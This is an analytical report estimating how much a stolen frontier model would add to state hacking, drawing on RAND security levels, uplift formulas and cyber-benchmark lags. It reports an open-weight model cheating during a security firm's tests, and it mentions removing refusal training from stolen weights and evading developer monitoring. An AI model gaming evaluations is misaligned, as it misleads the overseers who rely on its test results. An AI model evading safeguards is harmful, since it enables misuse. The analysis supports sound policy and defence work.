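# How much a stolen frontier AI model would add to state hacking

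## What would be stolen, and how state hackers work

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run huge amounts of text and other data through the model and keep adjusting the numbers until its outputs improve. Nearly everything the model can do, from translating a letter to spotting a flaw in a web browser, comes from the weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models private, and security officials expect foreign intelligence services to try to steal them. How much a stolen copy would add to a state's hacking depends on what comes with the file and on what the hackers can already do.

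### What a thief gets

The standard work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. It singles out the weights because they contain the results of all the expensive training in a form that a thief can copy. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because many employees need to know it and an engineer could memorise it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

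A stolen copy of the weights does not expire. The developer cannot switch it off when it runs on someone else's machines, or see the requests and answers. The developer can cut off ordinary access, as an incident in April 2026 showed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had not released generally. They had access to that model for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it.

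A thief would also leave behind many of the developer's safeguards. According to the same blog, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ only in their classifiers, which are separate programs that screen traffic and block dangerous uses. Someone who stole the weights of the restricted product would therefore have the unrestricted one too. Training also makes the model refuse some dangerous requests, and a stolen copy would keep that behavior, but the thief could try to remove it with further training.

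All of this concerns closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private and which others can use only through the developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, sometimes without the training data, and anyone may download, run and modify the model. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, observed that publishing weights makes use and misuse harder to monitor than when people can reach a model only through a website or programming interface. A state that wants a model without supervision can therefore already get one legally and for free, though stealing a closed model would give it a better one.

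Two other kinds of loss are often called theft. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a different model to imitate them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's definition of a distillation attack, which centres on the unauthorised, systematic extraction of "output transcripts". The imitation is often useful, but the attacker never obtains the original weights. The other loss is know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats this separately, because it is held in source code, documents and people's memories, and people can pass some of it on in a short conversation. Know-how may help a country train its own model later, but only the weights give it the developer's model immediately.

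### Finding, building, intruding

State hacking consists of three kinds of work, and a model that is good at one need not be good at the others.

The first is finding vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could use. The most valuable are zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about or has not yet patched. The second is building exploits, the programs needed to take advantage of a flaw and reliably make the system do what the attacker wants. The third and longest is the intrusion operation, which involves entering a network, moving through it, staying hidden, and taking data or causing damage.

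Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, involved all three. It came to light in 2010, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged it. The security company Symantec analyzed the code and found that it used four unpatched flaws in Microsoft Windows. The attackers had to find or buy those flaws, then turn each into an exploit that worked without crashing the machine or alerting anyone. Then they had to carry out the operation itself. The plant's control systems weren't connected to the internet, so the code had to get in through people and portable devices. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside experts estimated that Iran lost about a thousand centrifuges.

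Stuxnet is famous among security researchers for its four zero-days, but they were probably not the hardest part of the attack. The attackers also needed things that skill with software flaws would not have given them: detailed knowledge of one plant's industrial equipment, a way to test the sabotage beforehand, and the patience to stay unnoticed for months.

Automation has since reached all three kinds of work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes AI-driven software that automates each step of an attack and is used by operators ranging from state services to lone individuals. Similar frameworks are free to download. A state service that stole a frontier model would therefore add it to tools that already use AI.

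### Measuring attackers and defences

Most people in the field now use terms from RAND's 2024 study to describe both the attack and the defense in a theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each level includes the capabilities of those below it.

| Level | Who typically operates there | Rough size of one operation |
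|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with general computing skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One person with security skills, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking institutions, on standard operations | A hundred people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million |
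| OC5 | The top such institutions, on their highest priorities | A thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The second scale, SL1 to SL5, grades the developer's defences. RAND defined each level by the matching level on the first scale, so SL3 is the security needed to hold off an OC3 operation, and SL4 an OC4 operation. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes SL5 as the case where you are a nation state's priority target.

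The OC scale grades operations, not countries. The same intelligence service may run dozens of OC4 operations in a year but an OC5 operation only rarely; RAND notes that even the most advanced states mount OC5 operations infrequently. RAND's experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the lower levels, which is unsurprising because so little of that work becomes public.

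States can also steal weights without hacking. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, among them bribery, extortion, wiretaps and placing a candidate in a job. Developers treat the last of these as a current threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company says it has been and expects to remain a target of people "seeking employment under false identities". OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff.

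### How well the developers protect their weights

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that both companies stand at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters repeated the report but said it could not verify it, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has since examined both firms' defences, said on the record that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

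Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact grade, since an outsider can hardly tell a weak level 3 from a strong one. It matters less for the question of states, because Anthropic says in its own risk report that it designed its current protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company does not claim to protect against sophisticated insiders or states that attack with novel chains of zero-days, and it adds that no frontier developer currently can. An earlier analysis, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, had also placed frontier companies at roughly level 3. If these accounts are right, a state might be able to steal the weights with a standard operation rather than one of its rare top-priority ones.

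Better security could slow the work of building models, which helps explain why the companies' security still falls short. Rosen's list of measures, reported in Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, includes cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the labs to do more. Meanwhile, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company expects its stricter customer checks and defences against distillation to make theft comparatively more attractive, because they make the other routes to an unsupervised model more expensive.

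No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The closest known cases are leaks. RAND counted one, arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cited Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had already given LLaMA to outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer. Nobody has shown that a state was behind either leak. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, but not a model.

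The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An intelligence service that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know about the theft.

### Elite units, second-tier services and their countries' AI

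State hacking organisations differ greatly in what they can do alone. An elite unit is one that can develop its own zero-day exploits and run long covert operations against well-defended targets. A second-tier service also runs real operations, sometimes very damaging ones, but relies mostly on known vulnerabilities, bought tools or contractors. RAND's list of attack methods includes four of increasing difficulty: attacking software whose owner has not installed an available patch, exploiting flaws that someone has reported but nobody has fully fixed, using individual zero-days, and using zero-days at scale. Second-tier services mostly use the first two, while elite units can use all four.

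RAND gives the example of an analyst who prices an attack on the Chrome browser at $500,000, the cost of buying or developing the flaw it needs. A state that already has the staff and infrastructure can use the same capabilities many times, so each further attack costs it much less than that sum suggests. A new tool that makes exploits cheaper therefore saves an elite unit less than the market price implies.

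None of this depends on whether the unit's country has good AI companies. People tend to confuse skill at hacking with strength in AI, perhaps because China has both, but the two don't consistently go together across the four states that Western governments worry about most.

China has elite units and by far the strongest AI industry of the four. RAND cites a remark by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, that implied a workforce of more than 175,000 hackers, though headcount is weak evidence of skill. Their targets are better evidence. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to a New York Times report that The Jerusalem Post carried through Reuters. China has historically denied such allegations. Chinese companies also publish many of the best open-weight models, which researchers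 told CBS News (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*) is closing the gap with the United States.

Russia has elite hacking units but lacks an AI industry of the same standard. In 2021 the US government attributed the SolarWinds operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had hidden its code in a software update that went to thousands of organisations, then spied on a small number of them for months. Russian firms such as Sber and Yandex train their own language models, but none is close to the frontier.

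North Korea is harder to place, but it probably has some elite teams inside a service that otherwise looks second-tier. It allegedly spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on hacking, around $400 million to $800 million by the figures RAND cites. In 2025 the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and its hackers have used zero-days. Yet much of its success comes from deceiving people, including by getting its own workers hired abroad under false names. It has no known AI developer of international importance.

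Iran fits the second tier best. Its hackers have caused serious damage. US officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. But American advisories on Iranian groups mostly describe break-ins through flaws that were already public. Iran's AI industry is small, and sanctions limit the hardware it can buy.

These placements are rough, and classified evidence might change any of them except perhaps China's. They do suggest that the claim "elite units would gain little" could hold for China but not for Russia. A Chinese unit can use strong domestic models and might get help from their developers, while an equally skilled Russian unit has to use what others release or sell. Open-weight models narrow that difference because the Russian unit can download the same Chinese models as anyone else, though these are some months behind the best closed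 models.

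## What counts as uplift, and compared with what

A Russian unit that stole a frontier model would gain only what that model could do for it beyond the Chinese models it can already download. Marginal uplift is the name for that remainder. In symbols,

U = V(B + M) − V(B)

where M is the stolen model, B is the baseline (everything the service has without the theft) and V is some measure of what the service gets done.

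Uplift could be measured by the number of usable exploits per month, the number of targets reached, the share of attempts that succeed, or the staff time saved. The choice of measure can change how much a model appears to add. A unit that already succeeds in nine out of ten attempts can gain at most one more success in ten, so any model would appear to add little to its success rate. Yet the same model might let half the staff do all the current work and free the other half for new targets.

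Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same subtraction for harm. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without, and take the difference. In their worked example, they assume that nation-state attackers get little uplift, so the example is not evidence that elite units gain little.

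### Uplift is not capability

Most test scores describe a model's total capability, meaning what it can do alone. A very capable model may add little to a unit whose staff and tools can already do the same things. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "uplift", where AI helps a human attacker, from "autonomy", where AI runs the attack itself. But it measures uplift with capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles that the model solves alone in a sandbox. The test includes no people working without the model, so the score can't show how much the model helps them.

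Company safety policies vary just as much. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind defines its threshold for dangerous cyber capability by comparison with the world "without generative AI", while OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds only by what the model can do. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI does use a baseline. Its test, quoted by the research group SaferAI in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, is whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021.

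That kind of test makes sense for a public release, where the worry is that many unskilled people will suddenly acquire a skill. It's a poor guide to how much a model would help a state service. A professional doesn't need much of the explanation that helps a novice, but can check and correct a model's work in ways a novice can't. A state hacking in 2026 also has much better tools than were available in 2021.

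The closest thing to a direct measurement of what a frontier model adds over the available alternatives is a study of defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. The study compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which couldn't get the model but could use Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month.

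So a much better model added a lot even for large, expert organisations that already had AI, but I would not apply the number to attackers.

The firms were searching code they knew well, Anthropic had chosen them, and Chinese firms publish flaws under different rules. Turning a disclosed flaw into a working exploit also takes further work.

### What belongs in the baseline

Leaving something out of the baseline nearly always makes the theft look more valuable than it is.

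| Part of the baseline | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Staff | The estimate credits the model with exploits that people in the unit could have written. The error is largest for elite units. |
| Tools and bought exploits | A capability that the service could have bought looks new, when the theft only makes it cheaper. |
| Domestic models | The estimate for China comes out too high. Those for Iran and North Korea hardly change. |
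| Open-weight models | Every country's estimate comes out too high, because anyone can download them. |
| Commercial access, including false accounts | A service that already uses the model seems to be getting it for the first time. |

Scores on ExploitBench give a sense of how large these errors are. The test measures how far a model gets in building exploits for 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a browser component. Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, gives 32 for the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 and 24 for the best open-weight model before it.

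If those scores are comparable, stealing Mythos Preview adds 57 points compared with having no model, 33 compared with the older open-weight model, and 25 compared with Kimi K3. For a service that could make full use of GPT-5.5 through a commercial account, the gain is less than 17 points. Even that figure doesn't account for the service's staff, some of whom may be able to write browser exploits themselves.

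The uplift from a stolen model also depends on how much computing power is spent running it. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system. Performance rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the computing power spent on an attempt, and the researchers saw no plateau. Two intelligence services with the same stolen model could therefore get quite different results from it.

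The baseline also moves. In July 2026, Kimi K3 reduced the advantage of a stolen Mythos Preview by eight points, although Mythos Preview hadn't changed. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives this kind of movement as a reason fixed cyber thresholds are hard to set.

A moving baseline is right for judging a theft, but it can mislead when companies use it to judge their own releases, because each model may add little danger beyond the one before while the total keeps growing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

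### Three hard cases

If an intelligence service already uses a model through false accounts, that model is part of the baseline. Stealing it adds only what an account can't provide, which is freedom from refusals, monitoring and sudden account closure, and the ability to retrain the model. State hackers do use commercial models. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that relied on its model Claude. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the campaign was attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

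That freedom is worth more when the developer's safeguards work well. If they are easy to get around, the theft adds little. Anterola and colleagues represent the freedom with a multiplier, set at 1 for a model that the public can reach through the developer's service. The multiplier is lower for restricted access and can be above 1 for open weights, because users can copy and alter the model. A stolen copy gives one state much the same freedom as open weights.

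A stolen model that is no better than the best open-weight one provides almost no uplift, however dangerous it may be in absolute terms. Two models with equal scores might still find somewhat different flaws, so an intelligence service could gain a little from running both. Open-weight models could match even a well-chosen stolen model, since they have been trailing closed ones by months rather than years.

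By contrast, a model that the developer never released can't be in any state's baseline, so the uplift is the whole gap between that model and the next best alternative. Defenders may not have it either. Glasswing firms used Mythos Preview to remove flaws from their software, which leaves fewer for anyone who steals the model later. If nobody had used the stolen model for defence, the thief could search code that hadn't been fixed this way. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so they have to estimate V(B + M) from the developer's statements or the trend in earlier models.

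### Ratio and difference

Even when everyone agrees on the baseline, the ranking of two services can depend on whether uplift is measured as an absolute or a proportional gain. In an invented example, a stolen model takes an elite unit from 20 usable exploits a month to 30, and a second-tier service from 1 to 4.

| Invented example | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite unit | 20 | 30 | +10 | 1.5 |
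| Second-tier service | 1 | 4 | +3 | 4 |

The elite unit gains more exploits, while the second-tier service increases its output by a larger factor. Which one gains more therefore depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio, and two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the answer.

Whether to use the difference or the ratio depends on the decision. A government that wants to know how many more attacks to expect needs the difference. The ratio is more useful for judging whether a service that used to be a nuisance has become a serious threat. But ratios exaggerate gains from a low starting point, and they are undefined when a service starts from zero. Neither figure measures how useful the exploits are. The elite unit may not use its extra ten if it already has more than its operators need.

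### The SaferAI risk models

The most detailed public attempt to quantify AI's help to attackers uses ratios. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the nine risk models that SaferAI published in December 2025. The scenarios range from OC1 to OC5 on RAND's scale. Six involve criminals carrying out phishing, data theft, ransomware and similar attacks. The other three are closer to state work: sabotage of a small electricity utility, sabotage of a large one, and espionage against a weapons contractor.

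For each scenario, the team multiplied four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to split the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the probabilities multiply.

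They then used past incidents and expert review to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. In the scenario of ransomware against small firms, they assumed that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that each attempt has a 6.4 per cent chance of success, and that each success does about $0.8 million of damage. The expected damage is roughly $102 million a year.

To account for AI, the team used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Nine security experts formed a Delphi panel, in which people make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. The panel estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete a given stage with a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. It also estimated the numbers of attackers and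 attempts, and the damage. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and combined them into a distribution of yearly losses.

The panel of human experts covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that the panel's work cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different security experts, and one human expert reviewed the answers. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some places more than ten times as large.

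Murray and colleagues separate three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attacks. Target uplift means attackers can take on larger or better-defended victims. The team had no simple formula for target uplift and found no clear sign of it in ransomware. In the sabotage scenarios, more attackers turned to large utilities, but successful attacks rose less against large utilities than against small ones.

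Volume uplift includes attackers who enter the field because AI makes hacking easier, but a theft by one state creates no new attackers unless that state shares the model.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline. In the other two, ransomware against large firms and OC5 espionage, expected losses fell below it. The team found that AI didn't consistently help low-skill attackers more than high-skill ones, or the reverse.

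The espionage result is only weak support for the view that elite units gain little. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowered the average. The study may also have missed gains to skilled attackers because, to save effort, the team didn't ask for new estimates of factors already at 85 per cent or more. Four stages at 85 per cent each give an overall chance of success of only 52 per cent. An attacker who became perfect at all four would nearly double that chance, but the model would show no change.

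The study's baseline is a larger problem for the question of theft, because it compares AI with no AI rather than a stolen model with the open-weight models that a state's hackers already have. The study also assumes that attackers can get around any safeguards, which would make stealing a publicly available model almost pointless. Finally, it holds defences fixed, but they changed in Glasswing. Mosk found that the share of participating firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to the share for Chinese firms.

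SaferAI hasn't yet checked its risk models against real incidents. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that it would work better to ask experts directly for the total damage, because they could account for defenders' responses and for more attackers joining in when attacks are profitable. The same commenter doubted that benchmark scores are much help in estimating the impact of Mythos Preview. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that their detailed answers show where they disagree, but conceded that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation.

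The inputs, which date from October 2025, also became outdated quickly. The best scores the team used were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. Mythos has since completed every Cybench task, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

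Open-weight models have also improved. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performs about as well on cyber tests as closed Claude models from November 2025 and February 2026, which are newer than the models behind SaferAI's estimates. Any intelligence service can therefore now download a model roughly as capable as what SaferAI's study treats as the best available AI.

A better comparison for a theft today is therefore between the study's late-2025 level and its "saturated" level, a hypothetical AI that can do every task in both benchmarks. Estimated losses are substantially higher at the saturated level. In the espionage scenario, though, the attacker's estimated chance of success is about the same at both levels, and the doubts about that scenario's estimates still apply.

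## How far ahead closed models are of the models a state already has

The further open-weight models trail closed ones, the more a state gains by stealing a closed one. Researchers measure this gap as a capability lag, the number of months by which one group of models trails another on the same tests. Recent estimates for hacking skills range from about four to seven months. These estimates cover only models that developers have announced, but a thief might take one that nobody outside the company knows about.

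### How to count the months

To find the lag of an open-weight model, researchers take its score on some set of tests and look for the first closed model that scored at least as well. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the calculation as a subtraction:

lag = D − T

D is the day the open-weight model came out, and T is the day a closed model first reached the same score.

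*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied the method to an index of general ability. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on the index, and the lag counted from Fable 5.1's release to that day was 93 days. Estimates that are consistent with each other can seem to disagree because some count to the open-weight model's release and others to the present.

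The lag also doesn't measure how much better the newest closed models are. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A lag of three months means that open-weight models have matched a closed model from three months ago, but they may need much longer than that to match today's best one if it was an unusually large advance.

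### What the cyber tests found

The most detailed estimate of the gap in hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen tasks suited a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight suited an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

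GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. On AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI based its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months on these results. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The July study included only eight expert-level tasks, so it provides the least evidence about the skills that matter most to an elite unit.

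The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, reached the same four months by another method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several sets of cyber tests using a statistical technique that psychologists developed for exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

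p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points higher should solve about ten in eleven.

By this measure, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. It matched only GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6, in overall ability, so it was closer to the frontier in hacking than it was overall. CAISI's test conditions were also fairly close to those of a theft, because its staff ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on their own servers, as a state would, and tested the closed models with the developers' external safeguards switched off.

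Open-weight models have improved since. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in July but remained well below the newest closed US models. The margin of error was wide because the overall score came from one test with 41 tasks. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. CAISI assessed it in September and found it to be the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work.

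Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October, compares GLM-5.3 with other models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's capability index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

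Epoch counted those six to seven months back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about two months. The lag is four or five months if it is counted back from the weights' release, as AISI does. Epoch's larger number is therefore not evidence that the gap widened over the summer.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
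| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 4 to 5 months (6 to 7 by October) |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months (3 by December) |

Kimi K3.1 Pro may have shortened closed models' lead in hacking again, but as of early December there seems to be no comparable public measurement of its hacking skills.

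Estimates of the gap in general ability have also fallen. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI analysis that put Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026.

### The House committees' claim

In November 2026, the US House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. They wrote that the assumption that these models remain "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity.

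Their main evidence is GLM-5.3. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could in April. The committees described the two models as comparable. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch's scores partly support their finding. GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on the cyber index, the same gap as between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

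The committees are right that six months is too long an estimate of the lag, at least when an open-weight model has just come out. AISI and CAISI had already measured a four-month lag in July, before GLM-5.3 came out. But the committees compared an August model with one from April, and closed models have improved a good deal since then. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. The evidence therefore supports a short lag but does not show that Chinese models have caught up.

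For a state considering a theft, the 11-point gap matters more than the lag in months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that analysts should judge the danger of Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are. That is sensible advice for a defender, but the value of a theft still depends on how much better the stolen model is than the models the state already has.

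### Errors in both directions

Testers may get less out of open-weight models than a determined user would. AISI says it probably underrated them slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. A state service could go much further by training an open-weight model on records of its own past operations. That would shorten the lag, but perhaps by less than it first appears, because the service could train a stolen model the same way.

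Public tests can make the lag look too short, because developers can train their models on similar problems and the answers sometimes end up in the training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software-engineering test that CAISI wrote. CAISI's two main cyber tests are both public, so they could also understate the lag.

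GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. It then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws. Taken alone, that result would suggest hardly any lag. Such practice probably does produce real skill. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser. Some of its other results deserve less credit because, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the model sometimes cheated when the security firm Irregular tested it.

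Easy tests hide the gap. If several generations of closed models all score close to the maximum, an open-weight model that does so too will look equal to the newest of them. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one high-school mathematics competition, against 99.5 for Mythos Preview, and was slightly ahead on another. On building browser exploits, which neither model had come close to mastering, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Mythos Preview 57.

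For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) against using one set of tests to compare models from different periods. AISI had to replace its older corporate-network range with harder ranges after closed models completed it. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now solved the hardest of these.

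The lag seems wider on long tasks. On the older range, a 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results from its short tasks, partly because it has fewer ranges. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

An experienced operator can keep track of the plan and take over at a difficult step, so the four-month figure may be more accurate for a unit whose staff direct the model closely. The seven-month figure is more relevant to a service that wants the model to work alone. Nobody has measured the size of the errors in these estimates, so a one-month difference between two of them means very little.

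### Models that nobody has announced

All the published figures use the date a closed model was announced. The developer has had the model for some time by then, and a thief with access to the company's network could take it before the announcement. Raschka likewise points out that labs may have reached the matched scores on the index of general ability sooner with private models.

Suppose that the best open-weight model matches a closed model announced L months ago, and that the developer finishes its models P months before announcing them. The newest private model is then about L + P months ahead of anything a state can download. A Chinese unit might also be able to use a domestic model before its release. If that gives it a head start of Q months over everyone else, then

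lead = L + P − Q

As an invented example, if the published lag is five months, and American companies hold their models back for three months and Chinese companies for two, a stolen American model would be eight months ahead of what a Russian unit has. It would be six months ahead of what a Chinese unit has, if that unit has full access to its country's private models. If American and Chinese companies hold their models back for equally long, the published lag is about right for such a Chinese unit. For Russia, Iran and North Korea, the published lag is too short.

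Little is publicly known about P or Q. Mantell and Stewart note that Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026 and released it to the public on October 13. In China, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching it. These intervals are minimums, because a company must finish a model before it can show it to partners.

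This correction doesn't apply to Mythos Preview. P covers only the time before a model is announced, and Epoch's comparison includes Mythos Preview from its announcement in April, even though Anthropic restricted access to it.

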